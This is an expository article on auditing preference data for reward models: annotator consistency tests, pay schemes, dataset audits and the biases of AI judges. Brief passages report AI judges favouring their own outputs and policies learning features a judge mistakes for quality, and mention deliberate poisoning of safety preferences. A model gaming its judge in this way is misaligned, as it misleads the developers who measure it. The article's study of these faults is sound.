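Developers can learn more from repeating a comparison if they change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the two responses. An annotator who always picks the first response would pass an ordinary repeat test but contradict themselves whenever the order is swapped. Swapping the order takes no more work than an ordinary repeat.

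Rewording a question takes more work, because the new version must keep the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because "complete" adds a criterion.

PluriHarms found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's scores for two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more serious than the other, and in 7.9 percent of cases someone scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the more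 serious one.

These figures depend on the judgement of one researcher, who decided which pairs were equivalent and, in the other pairs, which prompt was worse. Large differences occurred in 24 percent of cases for the reactor prompts but in only 5 percent for two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. The average score for the first reactor prompt was also 15 points higher than for the second, so many people may have thought that ignoring alarms was worse. If they had a reason to think so, the two prompts were not equivalent. A further survey found a similar problem in about 13 percent of participants, but that was only two people out of 15.

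Repeating a question, whether in the same words or reworded, can't expose an annotator who consistently misreads a criterion. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators.

### Does inconsistency change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the verdict on a prompt. For each annotator and each theme in PluriHarms, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of the annotator's scores within the theme by the variance expected in random groups of prompts. A low ratio means the annotator scores prompts on the same theme similarly. The more consistent half of the annotators scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. The paper reports that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

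In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent figure. Drawing from a random half would also change some close verdicts, so we need that comparison to know how much of the change came from inconsistency.

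The ratio may also reflect real differences in severity between prompts, not just inconsistency. Prompts about self-harm range from mild to grave, and an annotator who distinguishes between them will have more varied scores than one who gives them all nearly 100. The ratio could therefore make a discerning annotator look more careless than a harsh one.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain inconsistent ratings, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. Their argument is convincing for contested topics, where people can reasonably judge a response in more than one way. It is less convincing for greetings, where a score of 10 followed by 100 looks very much like inattention. The cause hardly matters in practice for greetings, since a developer can leave them out of the data.

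Another objection is that a better statistical model of noise could account for the inconsistencies. The reply is that an annotator who has no opinion and a badly worded question need different remedies, and that the errors favour leniency, so they won't cancel out. I think the first point is right, because no noise model can recover a preference that didn't exist. The second depends on the doubtful ratio.

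They respond to the objection about cost by arguing that even a small check is useful. In their example, a project has 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, so 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. With five annotators, each would answer 100 repeats, close to the 110 calculated above. They suggest that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough for a reliable estimate, but with the same 5 percent error limits, that number would detect only annotators who guess on at least about two thirds of the pairs.

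They concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting labels by these checks produces a better reward model, and this is the most important limitation. Their results also give little help with choosing annotators in advance, because age, income, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Inconsistency varied more between themes than between people, so a developer may gain more by rewriting the questions on a troublesome topic than by replacing annotators.

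### Paying for careful answers

Developers can also base annotators' pay on these checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a check with pay that rises in proportion to the annotator's score. They measure how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe effort directly. With n checked items, this loss shrinks as 1/n under proportional pay and more slowly, as 1/√(n log n), under a fixed bonus. Going from 100 to 400 items cuts the loss to a quarter under proportional pay and to about 44 percent under a fixed bonus.

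The fixed bonus does worse because annotators can work just hard enough to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in it because it gives the developer clearer control over the minimum standard. Under either scheme, annotators have a reason to do well on whatever the check measures. For example, if pay depends on answering repeated comparisons consistently, an annotator who always chooses the longer response earns the full amount.

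Peer prediction pays people by comparing their answers with those of other annotators, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2005) and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) among the work on payments of this kind. Paying for agreement alone would reward everyone for always choosing the first response. One remedy is to subtract the rate at which two people's answers match on unrelated pairs:

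| How both annotators answer | Match on the same pair | Match on unrelated pairs | Payment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully and honestly | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| By guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always the first response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always the longer response | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The first score is the same 23 points that appear in the kappa calculation. If other annotators are honest, and careful people tend to agree, each annotator has a reason to be careful too. But the last row shows that a shared shortcut can score higher than honest answers. This can happen without any coordination if each annotator expects the others to choose the longer response.

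This kind of payment also discourages people from reporting unpopular opinions. Someone who prefers blunt answers, and knows that most people don't, can earn more by reporting the popular choice. That may be acceptable if the developer wants to know what most people would prefer, but not if the developer wants each person's own view.

### Mistakes that careful people share

Lambert's *Preference Data* lists several biases that can pass from annotators into a trained model. People may favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, or answers that flatter them, and they may give too much weight to a response's opening words. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than flattery, which developers often don't think to mention in their instructions.

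To measure annotators' bias toward a style, a developer can ask them to choose between two versions of a response that differ only in style. If annotators choose the version with headings and bullet points 70 percent of the time, they are responding to the layout. Whether this is a mistake depends on the standard for a correct label, because a clear layout can make a recipe easier to follow but adds nothing to a one-line answer.

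A response's confident tone could have a similar effect when annotators can't verify its claims. If they take confidence as a sign of knowledge, they will agree with each other and give the same answer when a question is repeated. The developer could test for this with known-answer questions in which the confident response is wrong and the hesitant one is right. Golden questions chosen only because their answers are obvious may never include such a case.

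An annotator's state of mind may also affect the labels. Someone who has read distressing conversations for weeks might start to prefer gentler answers, and colleagues doing the same work might change in the same way. Their labels would still agree, and adding more annotators from the same project wouldn't correct the shift. This is a hypothesis, which a developer could test by having annotators label the same pairs at the beginning and end of a project, and by giving those pairs to people who have worked on milder material.

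Annotators might also use a chatbot to do the work. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than their human annotators did, so if several annotators used chatbots, agreement between them could rise. A capable chatbot would probably also pass golden questions, especially ones chosen by a reward model. The developer would then record an AI judge's preferences as human ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast work, which might expose some of these annotators, but others could avoid detection by waiting before they submit a copied answer.

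## Auditing a preference dataset

Checking annotators requires access to them. Many developers buy or download a dataset, or merge several dozen, and have only the prompts, responses and labels. They can still relabel a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong, or use software to look for suspect records.

### How large a sample?

Suppose an auditor draws pairs at random and compares their labels with trusted labels, meaning labels from a source that the auditor accepts as correct. If about 5 percent of the dataset's labels are wrong, an estimate from n trusted labels has a 95 percent margin of error of

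1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n).

A margin of error of one percentage point requires about 1,800 trusted labels, whether the dataset has 100,000 pairs or 40 million, because the formula doesn't include the dataset's size.

Detecting rare faults requires larger samples. If an auditor checks n random pairs and finds no case of a fault, they can be 95 percent confident that the fault's true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one pair in 10,000 rewards dangerous instructions, they would therefore need to check about 30,000 pairs and find no cases. Even then, a dataset of 40 million pairs could contain nearly 4,000 such pairs.

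Neither audit is very expensive. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) curated 40 million pairs for training reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They estimate that each human label cost 10 to 70 cents, and fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At those rates, 1,800 labels would take less than a week and cost at most about $1,300, while 30,000 would take 10 to 15 weeks and cost at most $21,000.

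Finding labels that deserve trust is harder. If the dataset and the auditor each mislabel 5 percent of pairs, independently, they will disagree on 9.5 percent, nearly double the true error rate. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people relabel their human-verified pairs without AI tools, the new labels matched the old ones on 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective ones. Reviewers like these couldn't measure a 5 percent error rate. If a fault is so rare that 30,000 checks cover perhaps three real cases, a reviewer who wrongly flags one pair in a hundred would raise about 300 false alarms.

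An overall error rate can also hide a subgroup with many wrong labels. Brainstorming makes up 0.16 percent of the Skywork data, so a random sample of 1,800 pairs would contain about three brainstorming pairs. Half the brainstorming labels could be wrong without the auditor noticing. To get a margin of error of one percentage point in each of the dataset's 12 task categories, the auditor needs a separate sample from each category, for a total of about 22,000 trusted labels.

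### Duplicates, sources and broken records

A program can find some faults, such as duplicates, without trusted labels. Duplicates give one judgement extra weight, and copies in both the training and the test data make a reward model look more accurate than it is. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed duplicates by deleting records that had the same conversation, preferred response and rejected response as another record. This rule misses two copies of a pair with opposite labels, because the preferred response in one is the rejected response in the other. An auditor should look for these reversed copies separately, since they show where annotators disagreed or somebody made a mistake.

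They also removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt from any benchmark they planned to use. About 23 percent of the pairs this rule flagged were false alarms. They recorded the source and licence of each of the more than 40 datasets they merged. AI models wrote at least part of the text in over 99 percent of the pairs.

Format checks can also find errors. HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,800 training pairs. In 310 of them, the preferred and rejected responses follow different versions of the conversation, so the label doesn't compare two answers to the same question.

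### Labels that contradict their neighbours

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF by looking for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. For each record, they found the 15 records with the most similar prompts. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the record's conversation and both responses and estimated how likely the annotator was to pick the response they picked. It then repeated the estimate after reading one of the 15 similar records, with its label, as an example.

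If the estimate falls from 60 to 30 percent, the neighbour's influence is ln(0.30/0.60), or −0.69. Song and colleagues averaged the influence of all 15 neighbours and measured how unusual the average was for that neighbourhood. A very low result means the label looks wrong once the model is given examples of how annotators labelled similar cases. A very high result is also suspicious, because it usually means the model's initial estimate for the label was so low that almost any example raised it.

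Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each of the 8,500 records flagged as most extreme with its most contradictory neighbour and judged whether either label was clearly wrong.

| Stage of the audit | Number |
|---|---|
| Training pairs scored | 160,800 |
| Records flagged | 8,500 |
| Verdicts from the arbitrator | 8,485 |
| Verdicts that at least one of the two labels was wrong | 3,516 |
| Verdicts that blamed the flagged record | 2,750 |
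| Different records judged wrong, neighbours included | 3,873 |

In one conversation from a similar audit of the test data, a user who had been drinking wondered whether to drive home. The annotator chose a response suggesting that the user try driving first, rather than one that recommended a bus or offered to call a car.

The arbitrator judged 32 percent of the flagged records to be wrong, against 15 percent of 1,490 records chosen at random. Checking flagged records therefore finds errors at about twice the rate of checking random ones, but two thirds of the flagged records passed. If 15 percent of the whole dataset is wrong by the arbitrator's standard, about 24,000 records are wrong. The audit found fewer than 4,000 of them, so a developer who corrected everything it found would still have most of the errors.

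Song and colleagues also calculated influence in the opposite direction, which is how much a record helps or harms predictions about its neighbours. On HH-RLHF, choosing records by this measure was no better than choosing them at random. It worked better on HelpSteer2, where people grade single responses from 0 to 4. The arbitrator confirmed 18 of 70 suspect cases, compared with 4 of 70 chosen at random. In one case, a response with apparently invented references got full marks, while a similar response with invented statistics got 1.

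### How far to trust the arbitrator

No person relabelled the training pairs, so all the counts above depend on Gemini's judgement. For the test data, Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat Gemini's work on 448 pairs of records. Gemini found an error in 38 percent of these, Llama in 35 percent and Claude in 25 percent. Any two models agreed on 60 to 68 percent of the pairs, but models with these rates would agree on 53 to 57 percent by chance, so kappa is about 0.3 at most. Gemini confirmed 191 wrong test labels, and all three models confirmed only 38.

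Gemini was much more consistent with itself, repeating its verdict on 90 of 99 training pairs. As with human annotators, consistency doesn't show that a judge is right.

Song and colleagues also found that, by the end of DPO training, the model preferred the annotator's chosen response in 71 percent of clean records but only 41 percent of those the arbitrator had judged wrong. This is good evidence that the disputed labels conflict with the rest of the data, but weaker evidence that they are mistakes, because a sincere minority opinion would conflict in the same way.

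The practical test of cleaning is whether it improves the trained model. Song and colleagues trained the same model on four versions of the dataset, using the repaired version twice. They measured how often each trained model ranked test pairs correctly, first with the original test labels and then on 142 test pairs whose labels they had reversed on the arbitrator's advice.

| Training data | Original test labels | Reversed test labels |
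|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Nearly all flagged records deleted, no arbitrator | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Confirmed errors reversed or deleted, run 1 | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| Confirmed errors reversed or deleted, run 2 | 69.0% | 70.4% |

The gap between the two repaired runs is almost as large as the better run's gain over the unchanged data, but the two runs also used different versions of the training software. A more careful comparison continued training from a shared starting point, with five random seeds per version of the data. The gain was 3.6 points on the reversed labels but only 0.15 points on the whole corrected test set. Because Gemini chose the corrections in both the training and the test data, part of the 3.6-point gain may only reflect the model learning Gemini's preferences.

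### Finding out which responses win

An auditor can also ask what the chosen responses have in common. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this without deciding in advance what to look for. The researchers convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder describes the difference using 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model names each feature after reading examples, and the researchers keep only names that also fit new pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen when length is held constant.

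They applied this to seven datasets, including one from LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. A response that refused the user's request was 31 points less likely to win, and in the raw data, voters often chose toxic answers over proper refusals. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 9 to 46 percent (guessing scores 25 percent), and its other abilities did not measurably suffer.

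Whether those votes were errors depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. The votes may accurately show what LMArena's users like, and reversing them replaces the users' taste with the developer's policy. That is a reasonable choice for an assistant's safety training, but the developer can no longer say that the result reflects what users prefer.

Features can also mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the annotators called themselves centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it had nothing to do with the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

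On average, the features provide only about two thirds of the predictive power of a full reward model. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because the numerical representations are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method would therefore probably miss an invented reference. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) instead compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can also reveal annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

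### Combining human checks with AI labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues wanted to match the quality of human checking on a dataset far too large for people to read. They first had AI models describe each pair's task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. Annotators used these notes to label a small set of pairs, looking up facts and having AI tools run any code.

The team then trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it against the human ones. When it got a pair wrong, they searched for similar unlabelled pairs and gave them to AI judges, along with related human-labelled examples. Repeating this eight times produced about a million pairs. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them, and the weekly output the team reports implies only about 100,000 human labels over nine months.

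The team filtered the remaining pairs automatically. It trained a "gold" reward model on only the human-verified pairs. One rule kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the earlier stage. In total, the team kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

Experiments on an early version of the data suggest that careful curation matters more than volume. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

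In a single round of curation, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. In another comparison, the benefit of human work depended heavily on the help people had:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
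| The same, with the AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

The smallest gain could be due to the data. The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and reward models trained on these sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The gain from the full protocol is too large for the data to explain, and it suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should buy fewer labels and give annotators the time and tools to check facts.

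When Liu, Zeng and colleagues reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were therefore probably backwards, at least by the benchmarks' standards. But they warn that some discarded pairs may be correct, because the filter has its own biases. They didn't have the budget to check. Checking a random sample of 1,800 discarded pairs would give the share of wrong labels to within about two percentage points.

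### Random errors and losses that allow for them

If annotators pick the wrong response at random in a share ε of cases, a true preference rate of p becomes

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If each label has a 20 percent chance of being flipped (ε = 0.2), a true preference rate of 90 percent appears as 74 percent. The ranking of the two responses stays the same as long as ε is below one half, but the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. A policy trained with a KL penalty will therefore move less towards the better response. For close pairs, the developer also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to tell which response is preferred, or 2.8 times as many in this example.

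In the B-Pref experiments on simulated robots, training often went badly when the teacher was wrong one time in ten. The language-model audits suggest that whether errors lean the same way matters at least as much as how many there are. Song and colleagues reversed or deleted 3,864 scattered records and gained half a point at best, whereas Movva and colleagues reversed at most 1,000 labels of one kind and the model's safety score changed greatly. The two studies used different data and tests, so the comparison is rough. Errors can also lean the same way because someone deliberately corrupted the data. *SAFER* (2025) studies this by training reward models on altered safety preferences.

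Some training losses are meant to tolerate wrong labels. Song and colleagues cite two for language models, provably robust DPO and ROPO. A standard way to build such a loss takes the ordinary loss L for the recorded label and the loss L′ for the opposite label, and combines them as

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

If the model gives the recorded choice a 75 percent chance, L is 0.29 and L′ is 1.39. With ε at 10 percent, the corrected loss is 0.15 for this label and 1.52 for the opposite one. If the recorded choice is correct, annotators record it nine times in ten, so the corrected loss averages 0.29, the same as with error-free labels.

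This correction works only if every pair has the same known chance of a random error. If the developer assumes a 20 percent error rate but annotators chose the better response in 90 percent of cases, the correction implies a true rate of 117 percent. No scores can produce a rate above 100 percent, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores. As in the grasping task, the correction also can't help when most annotators make the same mistake.

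### When a disputed label is a real opinion

Deleting disputed labels can erase a minority's views, and so can dismissing annotators who disagree with the majority. In Community Alignment, most annotators strongly prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent prefer paragraphs. If a filter removed that minority's labels, nothing in the remaining labels would train a policy to write paragraphs.

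Merging datasets creates similar conflicts. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes help a response win on Reddit and LMArena but count against it in HH-RLHF. A search for contradictions in the combined data would flag many of these labels, even though the annotators may have been judging for different settings.

The audits described here offer some protection. Song and colleagues told the arbitrator not to flag matters of taste, and they exempted about 2,400 unusual prompts from deletion. The exemption protects rare topics but not rare opinions about common ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues concede that their protocol may miss minority preferences. Their annotators worked first on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide.

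If the dataset records which annotator gave each label, an auditor can check whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same direction. Someone who nearly always chooses responses written in paragraphs probably prefers them, though someone who misread the instructions could show the same pattern. A developer can leave disputed labels out of a training run but keep them in the dataset, marked as disputed, so that a later auditor can reconsider the decision.

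### Data that outsiders can't check

All of these audits used public data, and the preference data behind commercial models is mostly secret. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preferences for training models. The proportions of human and AI data behind the latest models are also unknown.

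Contracts are part of the reason, since the default terms often forbid buyers from publishing what they make with the data. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. He expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. He says data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until customers threatened legal or financial action.

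An outsider therefore can't draw even the sample of 1,800 pairs. A developer could hire an independent auditor to draw it, then publish the error rate, the instructions to annotators and the share of labels it discarded, without releasing the data.

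## Using AI judges to label comparisons

An AI judge is a language model that labels pairs in place of a person. It can label as many pairs in an afternoon as the Skywork annotators labelled in a week. Many people call training on its labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The labels are cheap, but they contain systematic errors, and a developer needs trusted labels to measure them. Buying more AI labels or using more AI judges is a poor substitute for trusted labels.

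### How a judge labels a pair

The developer gives a language model the user's prompt, the two responses and instructions for judging which is better. The instructions may be a single sentence or a long rubric. The model answers "A", "B" or "tie". The developer can record the probability the model assigns to answering "A", such as 80 percent, instead of the verdict.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, also describes asking for a separate score for each response. This takes fewer calls to the model than comparing every pair, but separate scores can miss small differences between responses and may change more than pairwise results if the developer switches judges.

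Judges often favour a response because of its position, so developers can have the judge compare each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge gives response A an 80 percent chance of being better when A comes first and a 40 percent chance when A comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average is 0.49, which corresponds to a 62 percent chance that A is better. Half the difference between them, 0.90, is the advantage of coming first, in log-odds. A developer who collects only verdicts would see A win the first time and B the second, and could record a tie or drop the pair.

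*JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. By 2026 the price had fallen to about 14 cents for 40 labels from a strong judge, according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), although the responses in that study were short. Human labels for Skywork cost 10 to 70 cents each. Experts charge far more, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use AI verdicts to compare models, train reward models and filter synthetic data.

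### How often the labels are right

Recent judges do well when one response is plainly wrong. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, changed one answer in each of 150 pairs to make it incorrect. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the correct answer at least 93 percent of the time, even when the wrong one came with impressive-looking citations.

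Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, where exactly five answers in each set had no false statements. They had fifteen judges compare the answers in pairs, then ranked the answers by each judge's verdicts. Seven of the judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, always placed the five fully correct answers in the top five. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, placed only 56 percent of them there. The questions were simple and factual, so these results probably overstate how accurate the judges are in general.

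Agreement with people's preferences is lower. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compared seven judges with the votes on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Their results imply that no judge, not even Claude Opus 4.6, reached 85 percent accuracy on both the wins and the losses that voters recorded. Some of this shortfall comes from disagreement among the voters. If 60 percent of voters prefer one answer, a judge that always picks the more popular answer will match only 60 percent of the votes.

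Pairs designed to mislead are even harder for AI judges. LLMBar is a collection of 419 pairs labelled by people, and in some of its subsets the worse answer looks better. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini matched the human label on 94 percent of the ordinary pairs but only 58 percent of one misleading subset. The longer answer was better in 13 percent of the pairs in that subset, but the judge chose the longer answer in 40 percent.

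### Position, length and the look of authority

In their sets of 30 answers, Xu and colleagues elaborated some answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. They chose these answers regardless of quality, so any preference for elaboration is a bias. The table converts their estimates into the chance that a judge picks one of two equally good answers. The last two columns give the share of the five fully correct answers that ranked in the top five, before and after correcting for elaboration.

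| Judge | Picks the first answer | Picks the elaborate answer | Best five found | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 86% | 50% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 8% | 73% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 73% | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 38% | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Elaboration hardly affected the strongest judges' choices, but some of these judges strongly favored the first answer. Position matters mostly when the two answers are close in quality, which explains how Opus 4.8 could still find all five of the best answers. However, its figures come from a single set, while the other judges' come from three to ten. Padding an answer with obvious filler counted against it, so the apparent length bias was, at least in this test, a preference for answers that seemed to have more substance.

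Strong judges can also favor answers because they display citations. Zhao and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers with identical content, except that one answer also displayed source labels and blocks of evidence, so the right verdict was a tie. On questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51 percent and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47 percent. Source labels alone had a strong effect, while added length alone did not explain the preference.

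Judges also tend to favour their own writing. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which models rated their own outputs above those of other models. This bias is most dangerous when one model writes some of the responses, labels them and then judges the trained policy, as GPT-4o did in the Nash experiments.

One remedy is to tell the judge to ignore presentation. Without such an instruction, GPT-5.5 chose a slightly worse answer with citations over a plain one in 50.5 percent of pairs. The strictest instructions reduced this to zero, but the judges then also declared ties between answers with real differences in quality. In these pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out a step of the reasoning, and two human annotators agreed on which was better in 91 of 100 cases.

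Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by calling the judge twice. In the first call, the judge rewrites both answers as neutral records of their claims and support, and in the second it compares the records. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5 to 100 percent of these pairs. Each comparison needs an extra call, but this seems worthwhile when the policy is already good, because most of what it still has to learn is small differences like these.

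### Why several judges are worth so few

AI judges learned from similar text and tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, so their unanimous verdicts are less reliable than those of equally accurate independent judges. Three independent judges that are each right 80 percent of the time would all be right on 51.2 percent of pairs and all wrong on 0.8 percent, so their unanimous verdicts would be correct more than 98 percent of the time.

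If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then k judges provide about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on a classification task, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.39 the formula can never exceed 1/0.39, or 2.6.

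All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. When all nine agree, they could be wrong up to 15 percent of the time (51 out of 341). This is an upper limit because the task had more than two labels, so the judges may have given different wrong answers on some of the 51 items.

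*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten open-weight judges, but they were still worth only 3.51 independent ones. It also found that two judges trained in the same way from different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models is therefore better than running one model several times.

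Correlated errors among judges also affect audits in which several models confirm that a label is wrong. A developer can estimate the correlation only by comparing the judges with trusted labels, and the money for a fifth or sixth judge would usually be better spent on more trusted labels.

### Correcting a judge's win rate

Trusted labels also make it possible to correct a judge's average. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new policy's responses beat an older model's. People label a few hundred pairs, and it turns out that the judge recognises 90 percent of the policy's true wins and 70 percent of its true losses. On a much larger set without human labels, the judge reports that the policy wins 60 percent of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

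true win rate = (reported rate + loss recognition − 1) / (win recognition + loss recognition − 1).

Here it gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent. The apparent lead over the older model was entirely due to the judge's mistakes. We can check this with 100 pairs, made up of 50 true wins and 50 true losses. The judge labels 45 of the wins correctly and mislabels 15 of the losses as wins, so it reports 60 wins in total.

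This corrects the average but not the individual labels. Of those 100 labels, 20 are wrong, and the formula can't identify them. Suppose the developer uses a judge with the same error rates to label training pairs, and a "win" means that the longer response is better. Fifteen of the wrong labels favour the longer response and five favour the shorter one. The policy will learn to write longer responses, even though length is unrelated to quality in these pairs. The corrected loss in the previous section could allow for such errors, but only if they didn't depend on anything else about the pair.

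The correction can also give a less precise estimate than not using the judge. The table shows the 95 percent margin of error in this example with 200 trusted labels and an unlimited number of AI labels.

| Use of the 200 trusted labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error rates and apply the formula | ±9 points |
| Ignore the judge and average the trusted labels | ±7 points |
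| Combine both kinds of label in the best way | ±5.5 points |

The formula does worst because it uses the trusted labels only to measure the judge's accuracy and ignores what they show about the win rate. When the true win rate is 50 percent, a judge has to recognise about 85 percent of wins and about 85 percent of losses before the formula beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough at any win rate, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

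The best way to combine a large set of AI labels with a small set of trusted labels is a version of prediction-powered inference. The basic form takes the win rate computed from the AI labels on the large set and adds the average difference (trusted minus AI) between the labels on the small set. The best version gives the AI labels less weight when they track the trusted labels less closely.

### When the policy changes

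Training changes the policy, so old trusted labels may no longer describe the judge's behaviour. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the formula still works when the win rate changes but the judge's accuracy on wins and on losses does not. Suppose the policy improves until it truly wins 80 percent of the time, while the judge still correctly labels 90 percent of wins and 70 percent of losses. The judge then reports a 78 percent win rate, which the formula corrects to 80. Basic prediction-powered inference would give 68, because it would subtract the ten points by which the judge overstated the win rate on the old labelled comparisons.

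But the judge's error rates may change as well. Suppose instead that the policy gets no better but learns to add citations, and the judge now recognises only 50 percent of its losses. The reported win rate rises to 70 percent. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.7 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 67 percent, so the developer sees a 17-point gain when the policy has not improved. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a change in length, style or type of prompt could break their assumption. Preference training is very likely to cause such a change, because it rewards the policy for any feature that the judge mistakes for quality.

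The remedy is to collect fresh trusted labels for each new policy. At Skywork's prices, 200 labels cost at most $140. If an oncologist needed ten minutes for each pair, the same 200 labels would cost nearly $17,000.

Error rates also differ between kinds of response. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) groups responses by how confident the judge is and estimates a separate set of error rates for each group. It also keeps each estimate within a plausible range, so a few unusual labels can't produce an absurd correction. The method reduced mean squared error by up to 30 percent compared with the best alternative, and it helped most when trusted labels were scarce.

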